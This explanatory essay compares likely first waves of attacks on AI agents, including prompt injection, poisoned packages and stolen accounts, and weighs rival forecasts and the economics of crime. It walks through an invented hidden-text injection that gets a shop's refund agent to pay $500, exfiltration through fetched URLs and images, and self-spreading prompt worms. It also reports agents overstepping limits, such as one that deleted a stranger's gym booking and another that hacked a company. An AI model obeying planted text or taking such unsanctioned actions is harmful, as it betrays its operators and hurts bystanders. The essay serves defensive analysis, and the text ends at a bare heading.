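# Predicting the first large wave of attacks on AI agents

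## How the threat changes when an AI system can act

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, over several steps. A chatbot asked about a lost parcel gives advice, while an agent that works for the shop can look up the order, refund the customer and write to the courier. Agents can also edit code, book gym classes and trade shares, so anyone who can steer one can do harm without breaking into the systems it uses. Which kind of attack will be the first to reach many victims is an open question. The candidates include poisoned software that agents install, stolen accounts and keys, and instructions hidden in the text that agents read. Agents can also cause damage without an attacker. Comparing these threats requires knowing how an agent turns text into actions.

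It took a while for people to agree on what "agent" means. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, recalls crowdsourcing 211 definitions on Twitter, and now says that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, also requires the system to keep state between turns and to change its surroundings, through tools or other agents. For security, the ability to change the surroundings matters most. The essay *What is an agent?* divides tools into read tools, which observe the world, and write tools, which change it.

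### From a customer's mail to a refund

In an invented example, a small online shop has connected an agent to its support mailbox, and a customer writes that a $40 lamp never came. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, which lists refunds for lost orders among its example tools, divides what happens next into five steps.

1. The shop's application sends the model a request. It contains the shop's standing instructions, the customer's mail and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes.
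2. The model returns a tool call, which is a structured request that software then executes. Here it asks for the order record, and gives the order number from the mail.
3. The application runs the matching code and gets the record, which lists the parcel as lost.
4. The application sends the model the whole conversation again, with the record added.
5. The model returns a final text or another tool call. In this case it is another call: refund $40.

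The application runs that call too, and the money leaves the shop's account. The loop continues until the model writes a closing message to the customer.

The model only produces text, and ordinary code carries out any action, such as moving money. In OpenAI's sample code, the function for sending mail just prints its inputs to the screen. If a developer connects that function to a mail server, the same model output sends a real email. So whether a model's output is harmless depends largely on what the code that receives it can do.

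An agent's authority is everything its accounts, keys and permissions allow the application to do at the model's request. Authority tends to be wider than the task. The shop's agent has one lamp to refund, but the payment key behind its refund tool probably works for every order in the database. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the AI company Perplexity's response to a US government inquiry, argues that agents are given broad authority because it makes them useful. An agent that works out its workflow as it goes often needs files, databases, credentials and the power to pay.

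Unit 42, the research arm of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, built an investment assistant along these lines out of three agents. One talks to the customer, one reads financial news on the web, and one buys and sells shares at the customer's request. The researchers ran nine attacks on two versions of the assistant, built with different open-source frameworks, and found that most of the weaknesses did not depend on the framework. They blamed insecure design, bad configuration and unsafe tools. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against insecure design, so it has an incentive to find it, but the code is public and anyone can rerun the attacks.

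### Why a model obeys a stranger's text

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text to the model. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants it in content that an agent reads while working for someone else, such as a web page, an email or a file. NIST, the US standards institute, calls it "agent hijacking" when an indirect injection causes an agent to take harmful actions.

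Willison coined "prompt injection" in September 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command (*The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, 2025). According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, the company Preamble had privately reported the flaw to OpenAI four months earlier. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, then worked out indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Bing's chat and other systems.

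People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to break its own rules. Willison complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model's vendor. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in an indirect injection, which can happen when the user has only asked for a summary.

The attack on the shop is an ordinary-looking email to its support inbox. A line of white text on a white background instructs the assistant to refund $500 to a new card.

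A model can act on that line because everything the application sends in step 1 reaches it as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The sequence includes the shop's instructions, the stranger's mail and the tool descriptions, which OpenAI's software adds as text to the developer's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases. A program can send a database the command and the user's text separately, and the database engine will never treat the text as a command. A language model has no separate channel for such text, and it predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, whoever wrote them.

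Developers can put markers around untrusted text, or train a model to rank the developer's instructions above any that appear in a document. These measures make the model less likely to follow an attacker's instructions. But a trained model may not always apply the ranking, and an attacker can try as many wordings as he likes.

The argument from architecture rules out any guarantee that a model will ignore planted instructions. It would hold equally well whether a model obeyed half of them or one in ten thousand, so how often models obey has to be measured. David C expects that a proper fix may never come, but he doesn't claim to have proved this.

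### A deputy with two masters

The underlying problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, and choose a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to files there. The billing records were in the same directory. One customer chose the billing file for the debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write to that file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

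Hardy finds no faulty line of code. Checking for the billing file's name would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and banning the whole directory would break legitimate uses. He thinks the problem is that the compiler held authority from both the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, and could not specify which authority it was using for a given write. The company added a way to switch between the two, but soon found programs that needed more than two. Hardy's remedy is the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A customer can pass on only the capabilities he holds, and he holds none for the billing file.

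The shop's agent is a deputy in the same position, since it acts with the shop's authority on text from strangers. David C builds on Hardy's idea, arguing that programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy but that a language model is "inherently confusable". He says designers should assume the worst case, in which the attacker controls the agent's tools.

That seems right as an upper bound, though part of Hardy's remedy still applies. OpenAI advises developers not to let the model fill in values that the application already knows. OpenAI suggests this in its guide to reduce the model's work, not as a security measure. If the code knows which order a conversation is about, the refund tool should take no order number. An attacker can then still talk the agent into an undeserved refund, but not on somebody else's order. Chains of agents make the threat worse, because, as Li and colleagues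 at Perplexity describe, an attacker can manipulate an outer agent with few rights into instructing an inner agent with many.

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent acting as the user's deputy: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Users have ordinary reasons to want each one. A single mail tool can supply all three, because anyone can write to the inbox, the inbox holds password resets, and the agent can forward them. Willison's other example is the connector that GitHub, the code-hosting service, offered to agents. It could read private code, read public bug reports that anyone can file, and publish proposed changes. Chu points out that the agent may have permission to take every action in such an attack, with the harm coming only from the sequence.

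How stolen data gets out is the easiest part of an attack to overlook. A tool that fetches web pages counts as a read tool, but the address it requests can carry stolen text to the attacker's server, and so can the address of an image. Vendors have mostly responded by blocking these routes in their own products, which doesn't protect people who assemble their own set of tools.

The trifecta is a test for data theft. Other harms can occur with only untrusted content and one tool that changes something. Suppose the refund agent holds no secrets and can contact only the payment provider. It passes Willison's test, but the white-on-white line can still cost the shop $500.

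### When nobody has to act on the text

If the same line reaches a chatbot without tools, the worst result is a bad answer, which a person still has to act on. In many of the attacks that Greshake and colleagues described in 2023, the hijacked model had to persuade a person to disclose personal details or trust a phishing site. That person may ignore the answer, or get suspicious and ask a colleague. The same paper also outlined attacks with no human in the loop, such as one in which a mail assistant reads an instruction, looks up private data and sends it off. Agents are now normally designed to take such steps without a person's involvement.

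Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, put the difference in terms of filters. A filter can stop a harmful sentence, but it can't take back a deleted file, a sent mail or a completed payment. They call agent actions irreversible without qualification, which goes too far. Backups exist, and banks do reverse some payments. In ordinary cases the main kinds of action compare roughly like this:

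| | Payments | File changes | Calls to outside services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Fair for card charges, poor for bank transfers once the recipient moves the money on, close to nil for cryptocurrency | Good where a backup exists that the agent can't write to; otherwise poor | Nil for data that has left; bookings and orders often allow cancellation |
| Speed | Seconds to days, and banks hold some unusual payments | Thousands of files in minutes | A second or so per call |
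| Reach | The balance or limit of the account | Everything the agent's account can write to, plus any system that runs or copies those files | Every service the agent has a key for and every person it can write to |
| Who notices | The account holder or the bank, at the latest with the next statement | Whoever next opens the file; after a subtle edit, perhaps nobody | Often the recipient, or nobody |

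The number of harmful actions a hijacked agent can take is its speed multiplied by the time until someone notices. If it issues one refund every ten seconds from midnight and the owner checks the account at eight in the morning, it will have issued 2,880 refunds. A dishonest employee who needs five minutes for each would have issued 96. Li and colleagues at Perplexity observe that desktop security has always relied on people being slow and afraid of getting caught, and neither restrains an agent. They also warn that recovery mechanisms may replay actions, so a system that restarts after a fault could issue the same refund twice.

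The person who notices the harm may be neither the user nor the operator. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) commented on a news report about an AI assistant that had reserved gym classes for its user beyond the permitted timeframe. The assistant had also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. There was no attacker, and the loss was small, but it fell on a stranger. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which ASD issued jointly with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, treats the ability to undo actions as a design goal. In the passage that TinyFish quotes, it tells organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

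Counts of attacks also leave out the ones nobody notices. A missing $500 shows up on a statement, but nothing reveals that a mailbox was copied unless the thief uses it. If an attacker nudges an agent towards a more expensive supplier, the record looks like a normal purchase. Any count of incidents will therefore be biased towards theft of money and visible destruction, and so will any forecast that relies on it.

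### Putting a number on the loss

A short formula brings these pieces together:

Expected loss = messages sent × share that reach an agent × share obeyed × share executed × unrecovered loss per case

Each share applies to what is left after the step before it. A message reaches an agent if an agent reads it at all, which fails when a person or a spam filter gets there first. It counts as obeyed if the model issues the tool call that the attacker wants. It counts as executed if the application then runs the call, which it won't if the tool doesn't exist or the sum exceeds a limit. The last term is what the victim has lost after chargebacks and backups. (What the attacker earns is a separate sum. A wiped database can ruin a firm and bring the attacker nothing.)

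With invented but not absurd numbers, an attacker sends 10,000 mails to shops. Agents read a fifth of them, which makes 2,000. The models obey 2%, or 40. Half of those calls go through, and each of the 20 resulting cases costs the shop $500 for good:

10,000 × 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.5 × $500 = $10,000

That is a dollar of damage for every mail sent.

A chatbot needs one more factor, the share of people who act on its answer. Suppose it is one in twenty, and leave the other numbers alone (with "executed" now meaning that the bad answer gets as far as a reader):

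10,000 × 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.05 × $500 = $500

If a person has to act on the AI system's output before a $10,000 loss can occur, and only one reader in a hundred does, the expected loss is $100. A shop that requires an employee to approve each refund also reduces its expected loss, and the size of the reduction depends on how carefully the employee checks. If the employee approves 90% of the requests, the expected loss only falls to $9,000.

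In published tests, models often obey far more than 2% of planted instructions, though under conditions that favor the attacker. The 0.2 estimate for the share of shops where an agent reads the mail is even less certain. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a person or an agent reads a shop's mail, and the share will change as shops adopt agents. With the same attacker skill and model weakness, the campaign does $1,000 of damage if the share is 0.02 and $40,000 if it is 0.8. An attack that does little damage this year may therefore do much more once more shops use agents.

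The formula gives an average, which can mislead about waves. If each agent responded independently, the attacker would nearly always end up with about 20 cases, give or take nine. But many agents run on the same few models, and an attacker can rent one of those models to test wordings beforehand. In the extreme case, a given wording has a 2% chance of working on every agent and otherwise works on none. Then 98 campaigns in 100 achieve nothing, and the other two each produce 1,000 cases and $500,000 of losses. The expected loss per campaign is $10,000 either way. Reality will lie between these two cases, partly because a model doesn't give the same output every time, but the closer it is to the extreme case, the more suddenly a first wave would arrive.

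Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an agent which both reads and sends mail could also pass an injection on, like a computer worm. With the shares above, one mail in 500 leads to a case. A hijacked agent that forwards the text to 100 contacts causes 0.2 further cases on average, so 20 initial cases grow to 25 in total. At 500 contacts, each case causes one more on average. At 1,000, the number of new cases doubles every round until there are no new inboxes left to reach.

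## Stating the prediction so that it can be checked

In *Predicting The First Wave of Attacks Against Agentic Systems*, Jason Rebholz expects agents' own mistakes, supply-chain attacks and stolen accounts to do damage before sophisticated prompt injection does. He wrote the post the same week that GreyNoise, which monitors internet scanning, published a report on probes of AI servers. API Evangelist's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* (2026) dates that report to January 8, 2026. Rebholz's company, Evoke Security, sells protection for agents.

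His forecast has no deadline and no minimum size for a wave, so people could argue indefinitely about whether it came true. Most of the rival forecasts have similar gaps.

### Rebholz's argument

Rebholz expects attackers to begin with employees' accounts rather than prompt injection, because that method already works for them. They get hold of an account and use whatever it can reach, as the group Scattered Spider did at the casino company MGM after tricking the IT help desk. If the employee has agents, the intruder gets those as well. Rebholz agrees that nobody can fix prompt injection and that every system built on a language model is vulnerable to it, but he thinks much of the security industry was wrong to conclude that it must therefore be the biggest risk.

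He expects attackers to extend their existing methods to agents, both by using the agents attached to stolen accounts and by getting in through the many components that make up an agent. He cites an Amazon coding extension that tried to run destructive commands as an example of the second route. He also includes "rogue agents" in the first wave, meaning agents that delete a production database or do similar damage by mistake. He considers elaborate injections, such as instructions hidden in images, a real threat but "unlikely to happen today". He thinks GreyNoise's probes are misleading, because the first attackers won't come "through the front door".

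The argument suits his business. He mocks products that filter the text going into a model, recommends limiting and monitoring what agents do instead, and offers Evoke's help with that.

Attackers probably do prefer familiar methods, which is a reason to expect few elaborate injections but a much weaker reason to expect few crude ones. Criminals have sent bulk email for decades, and the white-on-white refund request in the lamp shop's inbox is a phishing email written for an AI agent instead of a person. If requests like that cost a thousand shops money, Rebholz's remark about sophisticated attacks would still be true, but his list would have missed the first wave. For a fair test of his prediction, every prompt injection should count, however simple.

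The forecast is hard to prove wrong for other reasons too. Rebholz calls his list "a sample", so he could add to it later. The Amazon case had already happened when he wrote. When a rogue agent deletes a database, there is no attacker, so the incident can't be used to tell which attack came first.

### Rival forecasts

In the same week, Willison (2026) made a competing prediction in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* that coding agent security would have a "Challenger disaster" within a year. He links this to Johann Rehberger's essay on the normalization of deviance, in which people get used to an unsafe practice because nothing bad has happened yet, as they did before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986. In Willison's worst case, a prompt injection infects a programmer's computer and then adds itself to the software packages that the programmer can publish.

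This forecast has a deadline, January 2027, but no minimum size for the disaster. Willison also admits that he predicts a headline-grabbing prompt injection attack every six months "and every six months it doesn't happen". The lack of such an attack so far is some evidence for Rebholz's ordering. But we would also expect a quiet period before the accident under normalization of deviance, so this evidence doesn't distinguish between the two views very well.

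Others have predicted attacks that spread by themselves. In March 2024, Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Ron Bitton demonstrated Morris II, a prompt that makes AI systems pass on copies of it (IT Brew, 2024). According to The Decoder's *Researchers develop generative AI worm that can steal data and send spam emails*, they believed that such worms could appear outside the laboratory within two to three years. *Researchers Create Self-Replicating Worm for GenAI Systems* quotes their stronger prediction that the worms "will trigger significant and undesired outcomes". One confirmed worm outside a laboratory by March 2027 would confirm the first prediction, but the second can't be checked until "significant" is defined.

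Nassi also helped introduce the term "promptware" for prompts that work like malware. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, published on February 13, 2026, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues argue that prompt injection is only the first of seven steps, after which an attack can persist in an agent's memory, take new orders from the attacker and spread. They support this with demonstrations but give no date by which criminals will carry out such attacks. Their argument is a reason to take the threat seriously, but without a date, no event could refute it as a forecast.

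Two more statements fail for the same reason. Claims Journal (2026) reported in January that the credit bureau Experian predicted agents "may overtake human error as the leading cause of data breaches". Because the prediction says "may" and gives no date, no outcome could contradict it. Underhill (2025), in *AI Agent Attacks in Q4 2025 Signal New Risks for 2026*, draws on data from the security company Lakera to call external data sources "a primary risk vector moving into 2026", a description that could fit several risks at once.

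The research firm Forrester was more specific in October 2025. Its *Predictions 2026* forecasts that an agentic AI deployment will cause a public breach in 2026 and lead to dismissals. Anyone can check this at the end of 2026, provided that the company says why it dismissed people. But Forrester attributes the breach to missing guardrails and to agents that sacrifice accuracy for speed, so the forecast could come true without an attacker. A correct forecast would therefore support Rebholz on rogue agents but provide no evidence about the order of attacks.

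Gartner, another research firm, has published two versions of a forecast about prompt injection. In its *Emerging Tech Impact Radar*, Gartner predicts that more than half of successful attacks on agents through 2029 "will exploit access control issues, using direct or indirect prompt injection". In an August 2026 press release, Gartner (2026) says that more than half will exploit "access control weaknesses and prompt injections" by 2029. Only attacks that combine the two count under the first version, but a reader could take the second to include attacks that use only one. Suppose that of 100 successful attacks, 30 abuse loose permissions without any injection, 25 use injection alone and 10 combine the two. The share would then be 10% under the first version, making the forecast wrong, and 65% under the broader reading of the second, making it right. Checking either version would also require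 a count of all successful attacks on agents, which doesn't exist.

A different Gartner forecast is closer to Rebholz. In June 2026 Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2028, 25% of breaches would come through agents because of poor machine identities (the accounts and keys that software uses) and missing policy controls. Intelligent CXO's *By 2028, a quarter of enterprise breaches will be traced back to AI* (2024) reported an earlier version, which attributed 25% of enterprise breaches by 2028 to abuse of agents by outsiders and malicious insiders. The explanation changed in eighteen months but the percentage and year didn't, which makes the 25% look less like an estimate of something specific. A share in 2028 or 2029 also doesn't show which attack came first, because prompt injection could be the most common by then even if another kind of attack preceded it.

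### Which attacks are attacks on agents

An agent can play four parts in an attack, and headlines about "AI attacks" tend to mix them up. With the lamp shop as the victim, they look like this:

| Part the agent plays | Example | Attack on agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A thief copies the key with which the agent pays for its model, and runs his own requests at the shop's expense | Yes |
| Way in | A mail gets the agent to run a command that lets the attacker into the shop's server | Yes |
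| Borrowed authority | A thief logs in as the owner and tells the agent to send him refunds | Yes |
| Attacker's own tool | A criminal's agent searches the shop's server for old software flaws | Only if it attacks an AI system |

Dave Gerry, who runs the security company Bugcrowd, predicted that agents would become victims of hacks. Axios' *Your agents can be hacked by other agents* (2026) notes that he spoke after OpenAI had disclosed that its own agentic system hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In that incident, the agents were the attackers. To separate attacks on agents from attacks by them, "AI system" in the last row should mean a running model, an agent or a server that passes requests to them, so a break-in at an AI company's ordinary servers doesn't qualify.

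The same row excludes the worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), which uses a language model to work out a new attack for each machine it meets. Researchers built the worm and ran it 15 times in an isolated network of 33 machines, where it attacked Linux servers, Windows machines and connected devices with common vulnerabilities. Such a worm could do enormous damage if criminals released it, but it wouldn't be the one that Nassi, Cohen and Bitton predicted, which spreads by fooling AI assistants.

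A case also doesn't count if the harm would have been about as large without the agent. For example, a thief who takes over an employee's account and copies the mailbox by hand hasn't attacked an agent, even if the account includes one.

The prediction also needs a rule for classifying attacks that fit two types. For example, a skill with malicious text could count as a supply-chain attack, because a skill is a package that somebody installs, or as a prompt injection, because it consists largely of text that a model follows. One workable rule is to go by how the attack reached each victim. It was a supply-chain attack if the victim installed or connected the component, and a prompt injection if the agent came across the text while working.

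The choice affects existing tallies. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), the research paper behind the article with Schneier, lists 36 incidents and studies as promptware. One of them starts with a malicious MCP server and another with a skill file, and the rule above would move both to the supply-chain category. The worm that Willison fears would fall into both categories. If 20 programmers caught it from a web page that their agents read, and 2,000 more from packages those 20 had published, it would count as 20 injections and 2,000 supply-chain cases, and both Willison and Rebholz could claim to have predicted it.

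### When a type of attack becomes a wave

The thresholds here are this reference's own proposal. A type of attack becomes a wave when, within 90 days, it has harmed at least 1,000 victims or caused at least $100 million in unrecovered losses. A person or organisation counts as one victim, however many agents they run. The attacker must have used an agent or taken something that belonged to it, such as a key, so downloading a poisoned package isn't enough by itself.

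Two thresholds are necessary because the types of attack differ in how many victims they reach and how much each victim loses. If a thousand shops lose $500 each, the total is $500,000, which is a wave in the ordinary sense but far below the loss threshold. Stolen accounts often take the attacker hours of work per victim, so they may never reach a thousand victims in 90 days, but a single large company could lose $100 million.

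These thresholds are round numbers and someone else might pick others, so the exercise is worth repeating with thresholds ten times lower and ten times higher. The exact numbers don't matter if supply-chain attacks come first at all three levels. Otherwise, which attacks come first depends on how "large" is defined.

"First" should refer to when the harm happened, even though the public only learns of it later. Suppose supply-chain attacks reach their thousandth victim in March, but investigators don't discover this until October. Prompt injection reaches its thousandth victim in May, and this makes the news in June. Anyone who declares a winner in July will pick prompt injection and have to retract that in October. Waiting six months after a threshold seems to have been reached would avoid many such mistakes, though not all.

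Agents' mistakes belong in a separate list with the same thresholds. They may well do large damage before any attacker does, and Rebholz would deserve credit for saying so, but they aren't attacks, so they shouldn't count when judging which kind of attack came first.

With these definitions, the rest of Rebholz's forecast becomes a testable claim that supply-chain attacks or compromised accounts will cross a threshold by the end of 2027, before any other type of attack on agents does. The forecast is wrong if prompt injection crosses one first, or if attacks on exposed AI servers do, since Rebholz dismissed attacks through the front door. If no type of attack crosses a threshold by then, the forecast remains undecided. If one of his types had already crossed one before January 2026, he was describing the first wave rather than predicting it.

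### Why different counts give different winners

People who rank the threats usually count whatever they have access to, which may be attempts, incidents or money. These invented figures for one quarter show how far the three can diverge:

| Type | Attempts | Victims harmed | Loss per victim | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection by mail | 1,000,000 mails | 40 | $500 | $20,000 |
| Poisoned package | 3 uploads | 2,000 | $200 | $400,000 |
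| Stolen accounts with agents | 5,000 login attempts | 25 | $200,000 | $5,000,000 |

Prompt injection ranks first by attempts, the poisoned package by victims, and stolen accounts by money. The first column isn't consistent, since each download of the package could also count as an attempt. Only the poisoned package would qualify as a wave under the thresholds above.

Attempts are the easiest to count, often with honeypots, the decoy systems that researchers set up to record attackers. A honeypot has no employee accounts to steal and doesn't normally install packages, so it will record almost nothing about the attacks that Rebholz expects first, however common they are. Session counts can also make a few visitors look like many. Of the 91,403 sessions that GreyNoise recorded, 80,469 (88%) came from two internet addresses. GreyNoise thinks that security researchers or bug hunters were probably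 behind the other campaign it recorded. A recorded visit also doesn't show what the visitor wanted. GreyNoise concluded that a professional was building a list of targets, while Didier Stevens of the security institute SANS, quoted in IT Brew (2026) on similar probes, thought that the visitors were looking for open models to use, not necessarily to exploit.

Security vendors see real systems, but only their customers' systems, and only through the product they sell. A prompt filter records suspicious prompts, so it would miss a thief who logs in with a valid password and makes ordinary requests. Lakera's figures cover 30 days in late 2025, and the attackers' most common goal was to get a model to reveal its developer's instructions, which may cause the victim no loss. Lakera's head of research, Rojas-Carulla, writes in *What Early Attacks on AI Agents Tell Us About 2026* that the data came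 partly from systems Lakera protects and partly from Gandalf: Agent Breaker, a hacking game in which Lakera invites players to attack.

Surveys cover companies that never publish their incidents. Gartner (2025) surveyed 302 security leaders in the spring of 2025. Of these, 32% reported attacks on AI applications through the prompt, and 29% reported attacks on the applications' infrastructure. With a sample this size, each figure has a margin of error of about five points, so infrastructure attacks could easily be the more common kind. Respondents could also report only the attacks they had noticed.

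Another reason lists of published incidents favor prompt injection is that researchers who trick an agent write a paper about it, and thieves don't. Most of the 36 entries that Brodt and colleagues collected are demonstrations. The first real financial loss they identify is from November 2024, when someone persuaded an agent called Freysa to transfer $47,000 from its cryptocurrency wallet, in a game whose organizers had invited players to try. The list suits the paper's purpose, which is to trace how the techniques developed, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often criminals succeed.

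Automated lists of incidents can include things that never happened. In April 2026 Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2028 a quarter of companies' generative AI applications would have at least five minor security incidents a year, up from 9% in 2025. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards has an entry for this forecast, *Gartner Warns of Rising Security Incidents in Generative AI Applications by 2028* (2026), so someone who counted entries without checking them would count the forecast as evidence of incidents.

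Financial losses are harder to inflate this way, but victims often keep them quiet or don't know the cause. If a planted instruction makes an agent reveal a password and the thief logs in with it a week later, investigators may find only the login and record a stolen account. The case would then count toward Rebholz's prediction, even though it began with prompt injection. A company might also make the opposite error, blaming a clever attack on its AI when the real cause was a weak password, because the attack is less embarrassing.

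It is better to list unexplained cases in their own column than to guess their cause. For example, supply-chain attacks might have harmed 1,200 known victims within 90 days and prompt injection 700, with another 600 cases unexplained. If at least 300 of the 600 were injections, prompt injection has also reached the threshold of 1,000 victims, possibly before supply-chain attacks did, so nobody can yet say which came first.

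## Working out which attacks will pay first

Most known weaknesses in computer systems never lead to a wave of attacks, because criminals can't make enough money from them. The same is probably true of weaknesses in agents. Estimates of what each attack would earn and cost are therefore a better guide to what thieves will do first than a list of everything researchers have managed to do to agents. This method only works for attackers who want money. Spies and pranksters have other motives, and one of the biggest early waves of computer viruses earned its author nothing.

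### Why criminals ignore most weaknesses

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, start from a puzzle. In one survey 90% of people shared passwords across accounts, yet estimates put the share of users who have an account hijacked in a given year below 5%. If attackers always found each person's weakest point, the damage would be far greater. The explanation they offer is that a criminal who attacks strangers in bulk has to make a profit on average, over everyone he tries:

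Profit = share of fraud that nobody stops × sum over all users of (chance of success × gain) − cost of reaching them all

Their example is a woman with $100 in the bank whose password is her dog's name. Suppose that 1% of users choose such a password, and that a program can find the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. An attacker then gets into one account for every million people he tries. If 100 attackers have the same idea, they all get into the same account and split the $100, so each earns a dollar for a million attempts.

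The $500 refund from the lamp shop has the same problem. It would be easy money if the attacker knew which shops let an agent send a refund to a new card without a person's approval. He can't tell from outside, so he also has to pay for the attempts that fail.

Attackers often find it harder to get the money out than to get in. Florêncio and Herley point to reports that stolen bank logins sell for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account, which suggests that banks catch most of the fraud. An attacker who talks an agent into a refund still needs a card he can empty before the bank freezes it. Attacks that produce something a thief can spend or sell immediately, such as cryptocurrency, avoid this step, so there is reason to expect them earlier.

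Criminals may also ignore a weakness when they have an easier one to exploit. Researchers found a clever way around the PIN check on European bank cards, but thieves didn't need it because European shops accepted American cards that had no such protection. Rebholz has doubts about elaborate injections for the same reason.

Florêncio and Herley limit their analysis to attacks on consumers by strangers who want money, which leaves out most attacks on companies. Their analysis also depends on people having different bad habits. For example, too few people use their dog's name as a password for anyone to profit from guessing it. Agents that share a model have less of this protection, because wording that fools one may fool thousands.

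Criminals are also slow to replace an attack that still works. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, cite earlier findings that attackers on the web used only about 100 of 50,000 known vulnerabilities. They explain this by the cost of building an exploit, which is the code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. In their model, an attacker puts off building a new one as long as

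C / (r × N) > Δθ × δ / (λ + δ)

C is the cost of the new exploit, r the revenue per machine, N the number of machines, and Δθ the extra share of machines the new exploit could compromise. The last fraction combines the attacker's discount rate δ with the rate λ at which owners patch their machines. It lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as owners patch faster. If the attacker already has a working exploit for the same version of a program, Δθ is close to zero, and a second exploit isn't worth building unless it costs almost nothing.

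They tested this on records up to 2013 from more than a million computers that ran Symantec security software. When a computer came under attack again, the attacker usually went for the same vulnerability. It took about 800 days before half the systems faced an attack on a new one. In the one clear exception, attackers used two different flaws in Internet Explorer 7, but the code for exploiting one was a rearrangement of the code for exploiting the other.

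The records don't identify attackers, so Allodi and colleagues couldn't rule out other explanations, such as a shortage of people who can write exploits. Their model also accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines each attack hit. But the basic point seems sound, and the same quantities seem worth estimating for agents. If a criminal already tricks shop owners by email, attacking agents would gain him only the shops where the owner would have ignored him but the agent obeys. There are few of these while few shops have agents. But C is also tiny, because adding a line of white text to an email is more like the Internet Explorer case than like months of work on a new exploit.

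### Mass attacks and attacks by hand

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) distinguishes scalable attacks, in which doubling the number of people attacked less than doubles the cost, from attacks that need work on each person. Spam is scalable, and one documented campaign earned about $2,800 from 350 million emails. If the spammer broke even, the campaign cost $2,800, which would pay for an hour of minimum-wage work on each of 386 people. Herley concludes that a criminal who works on each target individually has to find victims worth far more than average and be able to recognize them from outside.

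On Herley's figures, attacks by hand are more competitive with mass attacks than this suggests. The spam sold drugs to 28 people, about 8 in every 100 million recipients, at $100 each. The criminal working by hand would match that revenue if 28 of his 386 targets, about 7%, were worth $100 each. In an experiment that Herley cites, 72% of people fell for phishing emails that used personal details, compared with 16% for generic ones. A stolen password isn't the same as $100 in cash, but a mass attack won't necessarily earn more when almost everyone ignores it.

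Poisoned packages and prompt injections sent by email are scalable. Taking over an employee's account often requires a phone call or a tailored email, so the attacker needs a valuable victim unless he buys stolen passwords in bulk. He can see from outside how large a company is, but usually not what its agents are allowed to do, which makes it hard to pick victims for their agents.

Language models make the work on each victim much cheaper. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that criminals have had to choose between attacking many people in the same way and studying a few closely, because the studying took human labor. To test whether a language model could do that work, they ran one on half a million emails from the energy company Enron. It found over 600 passwords, and fewer than 5% of its hits were wrong. A conventional scanner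 found slightly more than 300, with nearly a third of its hits wrong. The model also found an executive's affair with another employee, which a blackmailer could use.

The scanner cost $1.50 to run, and the cheapest models cost $60 to $100, or 0.012 to 0.02 cents per mail. Carlini and colleagues calculate that the model is worth the extra money if a password is worth more than 40 cents, assuming that removing false hits costs nothing. By Herley's reckoning, the drug spammer could spend only about 0.002 cents more per mail before personalization stopped being profitable, so even reading mail with a model in 2025 would have been too expensive. But spam earns unusually little, and a fraudster who brings in one cent per mail can easily afford a model. Prices have also fallen quickly. Carlini and colleagues note that GPT-4o mini was more precise at this task than the original GPT-4, at a hundredth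 of the price.

They expect cheap AI labor to make obscure software worth attacking too. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so criminals have concentrated on popular programs. If a model can find the flaw for a few dollars, the small program becomes a target. This matters for agents because people connect them to many tools with few users.

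Models make mistakes, but criminals can live with that more easily than honest businesses can. If a tenth of the attacks fail because the model imagined a flaw, the criminal loses about a tenth of his income. (He may lose more if the failures alert his victims.)

A hijacked agent could reduce the cost even further, because it already has access to the victim's mailbox and tools. The attacker could launch a mass attack by sending everyone the same instruction, to find something valuable and forward it, and each victim's model would tailor the attack to that victim at the victim's expense.

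Cheaper labor helps every type of attack, so it isn't enough to predict which will come first. It helps most where labor was the main expense, as in taking over accounts and working out what they can reach. It helps less with poisoned packages, which already cost little to spread.

### When a smaller platform becomes worth attacking

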